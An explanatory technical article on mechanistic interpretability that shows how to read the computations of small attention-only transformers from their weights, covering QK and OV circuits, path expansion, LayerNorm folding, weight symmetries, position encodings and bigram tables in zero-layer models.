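# Reading what small transformers compute from their weights: zero-, one- and two-layer attention-only models

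## The models and the parts of an attention head

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every word-piece that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers in its matrices, until these probabilities fit a large body of text, but it does not produce a description of how the network computes them. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to recover such a description, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

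Some very small transformers are simple enough to analyze with little more than matrix multiplication. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2021), explains how to do this for models with at most two layers. A model's activations, the numbers it computes while making a prediction, show only what it did on the texts that were tested. The weights are the same for every text, so a correct reading of them also covers untested texts.

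### From text to prediction

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an earlier model from OpenAI, has 50,257 entries, according to the blogger nostalgebraist in *interpreting GPT*, and the 2021 models have a vocabulary of about the same size. In the equations, a token is a vector t as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix W_E has one column per token, so the product W_E t is the column for t, a vector of d_model numbers (typically 768 in the models described here).

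At the other end sits the unembedding matrix W_U, with one row per token. Multiplying it by a vector of d_model numbers gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_a = exp(logit_a) / Σ_b exp(logit_b)

The token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because a number added to every logit cancels in the softmax division. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to a single logit doubles the odds of that token.

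The zero-layer model embeds the present token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits are W_U W_E t and it can predict the next token only from the present one. The one-layer model adds an attention layer between these two steps. Attention is the part of a transformer that carries information from earlier positions in the text to the present one. In the two-layer model, a second attention layer can use the first layer's output, which makes induction heads possible. These components find an earlier occurrence of the present token and predict the token that followed it. An ordinary transformer also has a feed-forward network, or MLP, after each attention layer. Elhage and colleagues left the MLPs out. They call this a very dramatic simplification and admit that they had had much less success in understanding MLPs.

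### The residual stream

At each position in the text the model keeps one vector of d_model numbers, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token at that position. Every attention layer consists of several units called heads, and each head computes a vector from the stream and adds it back in. For the two-layer model, with h(x) standing for what head h adds:

x⁰ = W_E t

x¹ = x⁰ + Σ h(x⁰), over the heads of the first layer

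x² = x¹ + Σ h(x¹), over the heads of the second layer

logits = W_U x²

The residual stream is a running sum of the embedding and everything the heads have added so far. A vector added by one head stays in the sum unless a later head adds its negative. A second-layer head receives the first layer's output only through this sum.

The residual stream has no privileged basis, which means that its individual coordinates, such as the 17th number, have in principle no meaning of their own. To see why, let R be any rotation of the d_model-dimensional space, that is, a matrix with R^T R = I. We can multiply every matrix that writes to the stream (W_E and each head's output matrix W_O) on the left by R, and every matrix that reads from it (W_U and each head's input matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V) on the right by R^T. This rotates the whole stream, but each read undoes the rotation, since (W_V R^T)(R x)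 = W_V x. The logits are therefore unchanged, even though every coordinate of the stream is now a mixture of the old ones.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this for full transformers, including MLPs, and used it to shrink models by rotating the stream so that its least important directions fall into a few coordinates, then deleting those coordinates. The proof still works with nonlinear steps inside a layer because, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the reading matrix cancels the rotation before the nonlinear step and the writing matrix restores it afterwards. Transformers also rescale the stream before a layer reads it. The common method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from the others. The theorem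 therefore covers only RMSNorm, which omits the subtraction, but one can convert any LayerNorm model to that form by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices.

In trained models, some axes of the residual stream are special, although nothing in the algebra distinguishes them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of those coordinates reached extreme values, whereas a large feature in a random direction would have been spread thinly over all of them. They ruled out the architecture as the cause by multiplying a random rotation into all the weights of a version with RMSNorm, which raised the test loss only slightly from a baseline of about 3.02 nats. By elimination, they suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm,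 but did not claim to have proved it. Adam rescales the update of each weight separately and so favours the coordinates in which the weights are stored. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports their suspicion. A 12-million-parameter model trained with Adam reproduced the outliers, while training with plain stochastic gradient descent gave a stream without special axes.

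Single coordinates of the stream may therefore carry a trace of the training procedure, but what the model computes doesn't depend on them. It is better to avoid them when reading the weights, by multiplying matrices until the rows and columns of the product both correspond to tokens. Rotating the stream doesn't change what a token means.

It is less settled how much follows from the stream being a sum. John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the stream is additive but not linear in any very useful way. If we add a vector v to the stream at some layer, every later layer computes its contribution from the altered stream, so the final state does not shift by v or by any simple function of v. Hewitt attributes this mostly to the MLPs and the normalisation, and less to attention. His argument seems right for ordinary transformers but is weaker for models without MLPs.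 The only nonlinear steps left in those models are the normalisation and one softmax in each head, and the algebra of a head keeps that softmax separate from everything else.

### One head, step by step

A head works at one position at a time, the destination, and takes information from that position and the ones before it, the sources. It has four matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V each have d_head rows and d_model columns, so they shrink a stream vector to d_head numbers, typically 64. W_O has the opposite shape and expands d_head numbers back to d_model. At destination i the head does the following:

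1. It computes a query from its own position's stream, q_i = W_Q x_i.
2. It computes a key for every source j, k_j = W_K x_j.
3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key. These are the attention scores, and a softmax over the sources turns them into weights A_ij that sum to one. The weights for all destinations together form the attention pattern A.
4. It computes a value for every source, v_j = W_V x_j, and averages the values with those weights: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
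5. It multiplies the average by the output matrix and adds the product, h(x)_i = W_O r_i, to the stream at position i.

If three sources have scores 2, 1 and 0, for instance, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the head's output comes mostly from the first. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) includes two details that shorter accounts often omit. A head divides its scores by the square root of d_head before the softmax (by 8 if d_head is 64), and it gives no weight to positions after the current one. The division doesn't affect the analysis, since one can fold the factor into W_Q.

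Most descriptions of the transformer, beginning with the original paper, present the fifth step in another form. They stack the vectors r of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by a single large output matrix. With 12 heads of 64 dimensions the stack has 768 entries and the matrix 768 columns. Now cut the matrix into 12 blocks of 64 columns each. By the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices in blocks,

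[W_O¹, W_O², …, W_O¹²] · [r¹; r²; …; r¹²] = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + … + W_O¹² r¹²

because the first 64 columns only ever meet the first 64 entries of the stack, and so on down. Stacking the heads and multiplying once is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results. Programmers prefer the stacked form because one large multiplication runs faster than twelve small ones. For analysis the sum is far more convenient, since it allows one to study a head without regard to its neighbours in the same layer.

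### Two matrices in place of four

Putting the fourth and fifth steps together gives

h(x)_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

W_O may move inside the sum because it is the same for every source, and it may move past A_ij because A_ij is just a number. Now collect the stream at all positions into one table x, with a row for each position and a column for each of the d_model coordinates. The formula does two things to this table. A forms weighted averages of its rows, so it mixes positions and treats every coordinate alike. W_O W_V transforms each row by itself, in the same way at every position. The sign ⊗, a tensor product, joins the two into one operation:

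h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x

The factor on the left of ⊗ acts across positions, and the factor on the right acts within each position. In ordinary matrix notation, (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x is written A x (W_O W_V)^T. The tensor form is useful for combining successive operations, because (A ⊗ B)(C ⊗ D) = AC ⊗ BD. For example, a head computes the values with Id ⊗ W_V, where Id is the identity, averages them across positions with A ⊗ Id, and applies the output matrix with Id ⊗ W_O. Multiplying the three gives (Id ⊗ W_O)(A ⊗ Id)(Id ⊗ W_V) = A ⊗ W_O W_V.

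The first three steps shorten in the same manner. The score between destination i and source j is (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j), which equals x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j. For all pairs at once,

A = softmax(x^T W_Q^T W_K x)

where x now has a column for each position, and the softmax runs over the sources of each destination separately.

Queries, keys and values have dropped out, leaving two products of weight matrices. W_QK = W_Q^T W_K determines where the head attends. W_OV = W_O W_V determines what it takes from those positions and what it adds to the stream as a result. The two products share no weights, so for a given stream one could change everything the head moves without changing its attention pattern, A. The head uses softmax only to compute A, so with A held fixed, the head is a linear function of the stream. This is why Hewitt's objection does not carry over unchanged.

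W_QK and W_OV are both d_model by d_model matrices, but each is the product of two factors with inner dimension d_head, so its rank is at most d_head. If d_model is 768 and d_head is 64, W_OV has 589,824 entries, while its two factors have 98,304 between them. Such a head can move information from at most 64 independent directions of the residual stream into a space of at most 64 dimensions. The other 704 directions don't affect its values. W_V determines the space the head reads from, and W_O determines the space it writes to. Two heads can easily write to spaces that don't overlap.

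Another reason to read the products rather than the four original matrices is that the four are not unique. If W_V is multiplied on the left by any invertible 64 by 64 matrix M, and W_O on the right by the inverse of M, the two cancel in W_O W_V and the head behaves as before. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on this research, makes the same point about queries and keys in the exercises that accompany the 2021 paper, where applying an arbitrary rotation to both W_Q and W_K gives an equivalent head. A single entry of W_V therefore means as little as a single coordinate of the stream. The multiplied-out matrices are much slower to compute with, though, so nobody would run a model on them.

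### The models of 2021 and what came before them

Elhage and colleagues made the residual stream as wide as all the heads of a layer combined. Their models typically had 12 heads of 64 dimensions per layer, which gives a width of 768. One model had 32 heads of 128 dimensions, for a width of 4,096. All the models could take in 2,048 tokens at once, and a head could attend to any earlier position in that window.

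The formulas so far contain nothing about word order. Two copies of a token at different places have the same embedding, and a first-layer head would give them the same score. Many transformers deal with this by adding a vector for each position to the embedding at the start, after which it travels along in the stream. The 2021 models add it later and more sparingly: a position vector p, made of sine and cosine waves, joins the stream vector just before the multiplication by W_Q and W_K, and W_V never receives it. Press and colleagues had proposed a similar arrangement in *Shortformer* (2020). The score then becomes

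(x_i + p_i)^T W_QK (x_j + p_j)

and this multiplies out to four terms. One involves only the contents of the stream, and is the term in the formula for A above. Another involves only the positions, and through it a head can favour, for example, the position just before the present one, whatever token stands there. The remaining two are mixed. Since position vectors never enter the values, no head can copy one into the stream for a later head to use. W_OV deals in content alone, which makes it easier to read, and one of the two known ways to construct an induction head is unavailable to these models, because it needs position vectors in the stream.

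The paper claims no novelty for most of its mathematics, and it names *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) as the most striking precedent. That paper had already written a stack of attention layers as a sum over paths, where each path either goes through one head or skips the layer at every layer. Each term has the form P X W, where P is a product of attention patterns that acts across tokens, and W is a product of weight matrices that acts on each token separately. A ⊗ W_O W_V separates the two operations in the same way. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas used the form for a different purpose, to prove that without MLPs and the skip connections that make the stream a running sum, the output of a deep attention network collapses towards the same vector at every position, extremely fast as layers are added.

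The other acknowledged forerunner is the logit lens, the method used in *interpreting GPT*. Nostalgebraist multiplied GPT-2's residual stream at intermediate layers by the unembedding, as though the network ended there, and found that the results were mostly sensible guesses at the next token, improving from layer to layer. Elhage and colleagues rely on the same additive structure but doubt that the stream is the right object to study, because it is a sum of contributions from many heads. They instead study each contribution by multiplying out the weights that link it to the logits. Extending this back to the input tokens gives the path expansion of the whole model.

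## Writing a trained model as a sum of paths

The path expansion begins with the model written as a product that has one factor for each layer. In the tensor notation, the embedding is Id ⊗ W_E and the unembedding is Id ⊗ W_U, because both treat every position alike. An attention layer keeps the stream and adds the output of each head, so it is Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h. A one-layer model with h running over its heads therefore computes

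logits = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E) · t

Multiplying out the brackets gives

logits = (Id ⊗ W_U W_E) t + Σ_h (A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E) t

Multiplying out the product, which has one factor per layer, gives a sum with one term for each path from the input tokens to the logits. A one-layer model with 12 heads has 13 terms, one for the direct path, which skips the attention layer, and one for the path through each head. A second attention layer would add terms in which the output of a first-layer head passes through a second-layer head.

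Each term is easier to grasp for a single logit. Write D for the table W_U W_E and OV^h for the table W_U W_OV^h W_E (the OV circuit of head h). Both have one row per output token and one column per input token. The logit of a candidate next token c at position i is then

logit_i(c) = D[c, t_i] + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij · OV^h[c, t_j]

Suppose a model has one head, which gives weight 0.8 to a source token whose entry for c is 3, and weight 0.2 to another whose entry is −1. The head adds 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 to the logit of c. If the direct path adds 0.5, the logit is 2.7.

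The attention weights come from another table. The stream that a first-layer head receives is W_E t, and putting this into the formula for the attention pattern gives

A^h = softmax(t^T W_E^T W_QK^h W_E t)

Here t has one column per position. The middle matrix, W_E^T W_QK^h W_E, is the QK circuit. It has a row for each destination token and a column for each source token.

### Holding the attention patterns fixed

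The attention patterns A^h depend on the tokens through a softmax, so the expanded formula is not linear in the tokens. Elhage and colleagues handle this with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice on the same text. The first run records every head's attention pattern. The second run uses these recorded patterns instead of computing new ones, so every A^h is constant and the logits are a linear function of t. The QK circuits matter only in the first run, and the direct path and OV circuits only in the second, so one can study the direct path and OV circuits separately from the QK circuits.

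This separation is exact for the text that produced the patterns, but a frozen pattern can give wrong results if the text changes. For example, the earlier head with scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave its sources weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a token that scores 3 replaces the second source, the logits under the old pattern would change by 0.24 times the difference between the two tokens' columns in the OV table. When the model runs on the new text, the weight on the second source rises to 0.71 and the weight on the first falls to 0.26, so the new token has about three times the influence that the frozen calculation gives it.

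The QK circuit gives the new scores, so the two tables together still cover the changed text. However, a pair of tokens has no fixed attention weight, because the softmax divides by a total over all the sources in the context. Once the weight is set, a source token's effect on the logits doesn't depend on the destination token or the rest of the context.

### Folding biases and LayerNorm into the weights

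The formulas above omit the bias vectors that real models have, which are constants that a layer adds after multiplying by a matrix. We can always fold a bias into the weights by giving the stream an extra coordinate that equals one and storing the bias in the matching column. Elhage and colleagues note that biases in attention-only models mostly turn into biases on the logits. For example, a value bias b_V adds Σ_j A_ij W_O b_V to the stream at position i, which equals W_O b_V because the attention weights sum to one. In a one-layer model, the unembedding turns this into the same vector added to the logits at every position.

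Biases on queries and keys change the attention score to

(W_Q x_i + b_Q)^T (W_K x_j + b_K) = x_i^T W_QK x_j + b_Q^T W_K x_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K

The last two terms are the same for every source at a given destination, so they cancel in the softmax and the key bias has no effect. The query bias leaves the term b_Q^T W_K x_j, which raises the attention scores of some source tokens at every destination.

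LayerNorm takes more work. After subtracting the mean, it divides by the standard deviation σ of the coordinates, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias β. The subtraction is the same as multiplying by the fixed matrix C = Id − (1/d_model) 1 1^T, where 1 is the vector of ones. With the gains on the diagonal of a matrix G, a layer that reads the normalised stream through W and adds a bias b computes

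W · LN(x) + b = (1/σ(x)) · (W G C) x + (b + W β)

One can therefore replace W by W G C and b by b + W β, and delete everything in LayerNorm except the division by σ. TransformerLens, a library that interpretability researchers use, can do this folding automatically, and its documentation page *transformer lens.HookedTransformer* describes the function. RMSNorm has no centring or bias, so users should switch off the centring and the bias folding for models that use it.

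No matrix can absorb the division by σ. A matrix W' that did so would have to satisfy W'x = Wx/σ(x) for every stream vector x. Doubling x doubles the left side, but it leaves the right side unchanged because σ doubles as well. (Implementations add a tiny constant inside σ, which makes no practical difference.)

In a one-layer model this does limited damage. The stream in front of the first attention layer is just the embedding, so its σ depends only on the token, and one can normalise each column of W_E in advance. Elhage and colleagues did this for their one-layer tables. The direct path still needs the original W_E, because it skips the layer where that normalisation takes place. A second normalisation comes before the unembedding, and its σ depends on the present token and on everything the heads have added. With Ê for the pre-normalised embedding, Û for the unembedding with its gain and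 centring folded in, and the biases left out,

logits_i = (1/σ_i) · [ Û W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij Û W_OV^h Ê t_j ]

All terms at one position share the factor 1/σ_i, so one can compare the direct path with a head at that position. The same table entry may have a larger effect at one position than at another. For example, if the logits of two candidate tokens differ by 1.39, the odds between them are 4 to 1. Doubling σ_i halves the difference and reduces the odds to 2 to 1.

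In deeper models, the normalisation factors differ between paths. A path through heads in two layers includes a normalisation that the direct path does not, and its σ varies from source to source. Elhage and colleagues therefore warn that paths through different sets of layers are hard to compare. If we record the values of σ for a particular text and hold them fixed, as we do with the attention patterns, the terms add up exactly to the model's logits. But removing a head's output also changes σ, so we cannot tell from the size of a term how the logits would change without it.

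Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured this difference in GPT-2 small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). For each attention head, they multiplied the head's output by the unembedding, using the recorded σ. They then subtracted the output from the final stream, recomputed σ, and measured the true change in the correct token's logit. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). So contributions computed with a frozen σ add up correctly to the logit, but they predict the effect of removing a head rather poorly.

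A trained model can even use σ. The forum version of *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes "entropy neurons" in the MLPs of GPT-2, which write into directions that the unembedding maps to zero, so they add nothing directly to the logits. But they lengthen the stream vector, which raises σ, shrinks all the logits together and makes the model less confident.

### Models with LayerNorm removed

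If σ were the same for every token, we could fold it into the weights like the other constants. In GPT-2 it is fairly steady, except at the first position of a text and at the end-of-text token, where it is much larger. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tried replacing σ with its average everywhere in GPT-2 small at once, which broke the model. Its loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, stayed above 20 nats or became NaN (not a number), compared with about 3 nats for the intact model.

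Heimersheim succeeded by replacing one LayerNorm at a time and training the model briefly after each step. He handled the normalisation before the queries and keys separately from the normalisation before the values, which was more sensitive, and gave the first position and the end-of-text token their own constant until near the end of the process. Most of these runs used about 500 million tokens and took around two hours on one graphics processor. The best model had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, the collection used for the additional training, against 2.966 for a GPT-2 with LayerNorm that had received equivalent training. On the Pile, another large text collection, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. A rise of 0.05 nats lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 5%. Heimersheim estimated that this rise is like shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

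Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a term to the training loss that penalises differences in σ between positions, because the procedure did not work on the larger models without it. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) replaces the step-by-step schedule with a single gate g. Each normalisation becomes g times the ordinary result plus (1 − g) times a fixed rescaling, and g falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during training. The models from both papers had the following losses on OpenWebText:

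| GPT-2 size | LayerNorm kept, same data | All removed, Baroni and colleagues | All removed, Kanavalau and colleagues | All but the final one removed, Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.0126 | 3.0797 | 3.0685 | 3.0584 |
| Medium | 2.7390 | 2.7642 | 2.7715 | 2.7550 |
| Large | 2.6240 | 2.6384 | 2.6230 | 2.6277 |
| XL | 2.4799 | 2.5052 | 2.5305 | 2.5144 |

The performance gap is small, but it doesn't seem to be temporary. Baroni and colleagues trained their models for longer and found that the gap stayed about constant. The converted models are also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. On the unfiltered Pile, a very small number of sequences raised the XL model's average loss to 130, though its median loss was only slightly worse than the original's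 (1.09 against 1.01).

These models do solve the problem of attribution. The 49% discrepancy fell to zero, as it must when the direct path from a head's output to the logits is linear. Attribution patching, another common approximation, uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping activations between two texts. It did not improve, although researchers had often blamed LayerNorm for its errors. The models still contain softmaxes and MLPs, which are also nonlinear.

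Kanavalau and colleagues also explain why the last normalisation is the hardest to remove. Without it, training can lower the loss just by lengthening the final stream vector, because larger logits make an already correct prediction more confident, so the logits keep growing. Normalisation prevents this by discarding the vector's length. In its absence, they used a penalty that pulls the length towards a fixed target. Keeping only the final normalisation is a good compromise for reading weights, because every path is then scaled by the same factor 1/σ_i at a given position, however many layers it goes through.

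There is little reason to expect LayerNorm to be harder to remove from small attention-only models, and Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, removed it from theirs as routine preparation. Their models are diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. They trained the models with LayerNorm, replaced each σ with a constant, folded LayerNorm into the weights and trained briefly again. A two-layer model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) went from 117.5 to 117.2. But its score on a test of copying from repeated random sequences fell from 4.13 to 3.67 nats, while the three-layer model's score rose from 4.47 to 4.64. The converted weights belong to a slightly different model, and a particular mechanism may have changed in strength even if the overall loss matches.

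### What is arbitrary in the weights

After folding, many different sets of weights still give exactly the same predictions, so the differences between them are irrelevant to what the model computes. Four kinds of weight change that preserve the predictions matter most.

- Rotating the stream changes every matrix that touches it but no logit, provided that the LayerNorm gains have first gone into the neighbouring matrices, since a separate gain for each coordinate singles out the coordinates. Without any normalisation, the freedom is wider. One can multiply all writing matrices by any invertible matrix M and all reading matrices by its inverse, and the products between them stay the same. Even the angle between two tokens' embeddings is then arbitrary.

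- Within a head, the freedom to insert an invertible matrix between W_O and W_V has a counterpart in the attention scores. One can replace W_Q by M W_Q and W_K by (M^T)^(-1) W_K for any invertible M, and W_QK stays the same. With 64-dimensional heads, each inserted matrix has 4,096 free numbers.

- Adding the same row vector u^T to every row of W_U adds u^T x to every logit, and the softmax ignores it. In the direct-path and OV tables, this adds a constant to each column. An entry of 2 for one output token therefore means nothing until we compare it with the other entries in its column. Subtracting the mean row from W_U in advance is a convenient way to fix the constant.

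- Adding a constant to all the attention scores of one destination leaves its attention weights unchanged. In the QK table, this is a constant for each row. A score of 5 in one row and 3 in another doesn't show that the first destination token attends more strongly. Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to put the rows on a common scale.

The freedom in choosing a head's matrices can make one of them unnecessary under some conditions. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *$W_K, W_V$ is Probably All You Need*, proved that if a model has no normalisation and a single layer's combined query matrix is invertible, one can choose a basis for the stream in which that matrix is the identity, and the other weights absorb the change. They also trained GPT-style models from scratch with normalisation and with the query matrices fixed at the identity. One with 117 million parameters matched the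 validation loss of an ordinary model with 124 million. W_Q therefore can't be interpreted without W_K.

The path expansion can also divide the logits among its terms in more than one way. Suppose we add the same vector v to every column of a head's OV table. Because the attention weights sum to one, the head then adds an extra v to the logits at every position, wherever it attends. Subtracting v from every column of the direct-path table restores the original model. The part of an OV table that is common to all source tokens therefore acts as a bias on the logits, and only the differences between columns make the head's output depend on where it attends.

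### Position in the QK circuit

The QK table W_E^T W_QK W_E gives a score for each pair of tokens regardless of their positions, so it cannot explain why a head attends to the previous position. How much it leaves out depends on how the model represents position.

In GPT-2, the position vectors added to the embedding are learned. With W_P for the matrix of these vectors and s_i for the vector that has a 1 at position i, the stream starts as W_E t_i + W_P s_i, and a first-layer score becomes

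t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK W_E) t_j + t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK W_P) s_j + s_i^T (W_P^T W_QK W_E) t_j + s_i^T (W_P^T W_QK W_P) s_j

The last matrix has one row and one column per position, and it shows at which distances the head tends to attend. The two mixed terms describe effects such as a destination token attending more to sources at the start of the text. Position also enters the values and the direct path here, which adds the terms W_U W_OV W_P and W_U W_P to the logits. One can no longer normalise the embedding columns in advance, because σ before the first layer depends on the position as well as the token.

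In the 2021 models, the sinusoidal vectors take the place of W_P in these four terms, and the logits have no position terms. Elhage and colleagues explain how such a head can prefer a relative distance. Moving a sinusoidal vector one position forward multiplies it by a fixed rotation R, so p_{j+1} = R p_j. If W_QK acts as R on these vectors, the position term of the score is p_i^T R p_j = p_i^T p_{j+1}. This is largest when j = i − 1, the previous position.

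Rotary position encoding, which is common in newer models, adds no vector at all. It rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, taking the coordinates of the head in pairs. When the query meets the key, only the difference between the two rotations remains:

score_ij = x_i^T W_Q^T R_{j−i} W_K x_j

Rotary encoding gives each distance its own token table, instead of using one token table plus position terms. W_QK alone gives the score only for distance zero, where the rotation R is the identity. Rotary encoding also removes most of the freedom to insert a matrix M between W_Q and W_K, because M^T must now commute with all the rotations.

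| Scheme | Where position enters | First-layer attention score | Position terms in the one-layer logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | Added to the embedding | One token table, one position table, two mixed tables | W_U W_P and, for each head, W_U W_OV W_P |
| Sinusoidal, queries and keys only | Added just before W_Q and W_K | The same four tables | None |
| Rotary | Rotates queries and keys | A token table for each distance | None |

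### Computing with low-rank matrices

With a vocabulary of 50,000, a single OV table has 2.5 billion entries. It is the product of a 50,000 by 64 matrix, A = W_U W_O, and a 64 by 50,000 matrix, B = W_V W_E, which together have only 6.4 million entries. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping such tables in factored form and computing single rows or columns when needed.

Many summaries of a table never require the table itself. To find its eigenvalues, the numbers λ for which some non-zero vector v satisfies ABv = λv, multiply both sides by B. The result is BA(Bv) = λ(Bv), and Bv cannot be zero if λ is not. Every non-zero eigenvalue of AB is therefore an eigenvalue of BA, and the same argument works in reverse. BA is only a 64 by 64 matrix:

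BA = W_V W_E W_U W_O

The remaining eigenvalues of the full table are zero. For the QK circuit, the corresponding small matrix is W_K W_E W_E^T W_Q^T. AB and BA also have the same trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries.

Singular values and norms do not survive the exchange. If A is the column (1, 0)^T and B is the row (0, 1), AB has a single entry of 1 in its upper right corner, while BA is 0. Both products have only zero eigenvalues, but the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, is 1 for AB and 0 for BA. The code behind one diagram in the 2021 paper made exactly this exchange. A correct shortcut for the norm is

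‖AB‖_F² = trace((A^T A)(B B^T))

which again needs only 64 by 64 matrices once A^T A and B B^T are available.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) uses such identities to compare the weights of every component that writes to the stream with those of every later component that reads from it, in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. In the largest model, the stream is 32 times as wide as a head, and factoring reduced the computation per pair 1,024-fold. The whole comparison took 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and 15 seconds for GPT-2 small.

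### Row vectors and column vectors

The 2021 paper writes a stream vector as a column and multiplies it by a weight matrix on the left, as in Wx. Most code stores the stream as a table with one row per position and multiplies it by the matrix on the right, as in xW. Each weight matrix in the code is therefore the transpose of the one in the paper's formulas. The TransformerLens notes, *further comments*, follow the row convention and write the folded LayerNorm gain as W_ln @ W, with the gain on the left rather than on the right as in the column convention.

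Transposing an attention head's individual matrices affects its two products differently. The row-vector code computes W_V W_O, which is the transpose of W_OV in the formulas, but it computes attention scores with W_Q W_K^T, which equals W_QK in the formulas. Someone who converts between the conventions by transposing both products will get W_OV right but swap source and destination in W_QK. Papers also use different conventions. Karbevski and Mijoski use row vectors. Wang writes W_OV = W_O W_V^T, which is the same map as in the 2021 paper, with W_V stored as its transpose.

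Such a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. W_QK, W_OV and the full token tables are all square, so transposing one raises no shape error. It also leaves the diagonal, eigenvalues and Frobenius norm unchanged. A transposed direct-path table would list the tokens that tend to precede a word instead of those that tend to follow it, and many of these would look plausible. The safest test is to compute the logits for a short sequence of random tokens from the expanded formula, using the recorded values of σ if the model still has them, and compare these logits with the model's output. The two should agree up to rounding error. This comparison would usually also reveal a mistake in folding the biases or the gains.

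## Reading bigrams from a zero-layer model

In the zero-layer model, the path expansion consists of the direct path alone, so the logits after a present token b are simply column b of the table D = W_U W_E. (The σ of a final LayerNorm depends only on b here, so the columns of W_E can absorb it.)

The training loss determines the best possible table. Let P(b) be the share of positions in the training text that hold token b, and P(c|b) the share of those positions where c comes next. If the model gives c the probability q(c|b), its average loss is

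loss = − Σ_b P(b) Σ_c P(c|b) log q(c|b)

By Gibbs' inequality, no choice of q gives a lower loss than q(c|b) = P(c|b). Softmax ignores a constant added to a whole column, so the best table is

D[c, b] = log P(c|b) + k_b

with an arbitrary constant k_b for each present token. This is what Elhage and colleagues mean when they write that the optimal W_U W_E approximates the bigram log-likelihood. Differences within a column have a direct meaning. If "York" follows "New" 20 times as often as "Jersey" does, its entry in the "New" column should be higher by log 20, or about 3.0.

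### An example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary is A, B and C. The table below has one row per present token, so it is the transpose of D. The last column gives each row's logarithms minus their mean. This subtraction does not change the probabilities.

| Present token | Probabilities of A, B, C coming next | Logarithms | Centred logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | −2.30, −0.22, −2.30 | −0.69, 1.39, −0.69 |
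| B | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | −1.39, −1.39, −0.69 | −0.23, −0.23, 0.46 |
| C | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | −0.51, −1.61, −1.61 | 0.73, −0.37, −0.37 |

Each centred row sums to zero, so its third entry is minus the sum of the other two. A model with d_model = 2 can therefore reproduce the table exactly if each token's embedding is the first two entries of its centred row and the unembeddings of A, B and C are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). For example, the embedding of B is (−0.23, −0.23). Its dot products with the three unembeddings are −0.23, −0.23 and 0.46, and softmax turns these into the probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50.

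One dimension is not enough. Each token would have one number as its embedding and another as its unembedding, and each logit would be the current token's embedding times a possible next token's unembedding. The most likely next token would be the one with the largest unembedding if the current token's embedding is positive, and the one with the smallest if it is negative. The token with the middle unembedding could never be the most likely, but the example requires each token to be the most likely after a different one: B after A, C after B, and A after C.

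The best one-dimensional least-squares fit still accounts for 79% of the sum of squares in the centred table. It does well on the row for A, which has the largest entries, and predicts 0.09, 0.80 and 0.11. Despite the good overall fit, its predictions after B are wrong. It gives A a probability of 0.37 and C 0.36, where the true values are 0.25 and 0.50.

### Squeezing 50,000 tokens through 768 dimensions

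With 50,000 tokens, the centred table of log-probabilities can have rank up to 49,999, while W_U W_E has rank at most d_model, typically 768. Softmax subtracts a constant from each column of logits, which raises the rank by at most one. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) shows that a language model must get the distribution wrong for at least one context if the true log-probabilities have rank above d_model + 1. In a zero-layer model, each context is just the present token.

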